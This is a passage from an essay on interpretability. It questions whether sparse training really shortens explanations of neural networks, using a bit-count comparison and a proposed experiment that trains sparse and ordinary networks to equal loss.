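However, a circuit that is 16 times smaller doesn't necessarily have an explanation that is 16 times shorter. Gao and colleagues counted connections between individual components, and an ordinary network may spread a simple mechanism over many components. The clock network uses hundreds of neurons, yet a few waves describe most of what they do. Some of the difference in size could therefore come from how easy the mechanism is to see in individual components, rather than from how much there is to describe.

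A large network whose weights are mostly zero can take as many bits to describe as a much smaller network without zeros. For example, suppose a network has a billion weights, of which a million are nonzero. Each nonzero weight takes 16 bits for its value and about 11 for its position, so the network takes about 27 million bits. An ordinary network with 1.7 million weights, at 16 bits each, takes the same. Sparse training gives shorter descriptions only if the sparse network performs better than the ordinary one, and the comparison of circuits doesn't establish whether it does.

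A developer with a fixed budget would also get a much weaker model by making it sparse. Sparse training can't remove the unrelated facts that a capable model has to store, though it might keep them separate from the model's procedures.

A fairer experiment would train sparse and ordinary networks to the same loss at several levels of ability. Researchers would then look for the shortest description of each network, in any terms they liked, that reproduced the same share of its answers and mistakes. If the sparse networks still had shorter descriptions as ability rose, sparse training would really shorten explanations. If that advantage disappeared once researchers described the ordinary networks using waves or other shared patterns, sparse training would have made the explanations easier to find but no shorter.
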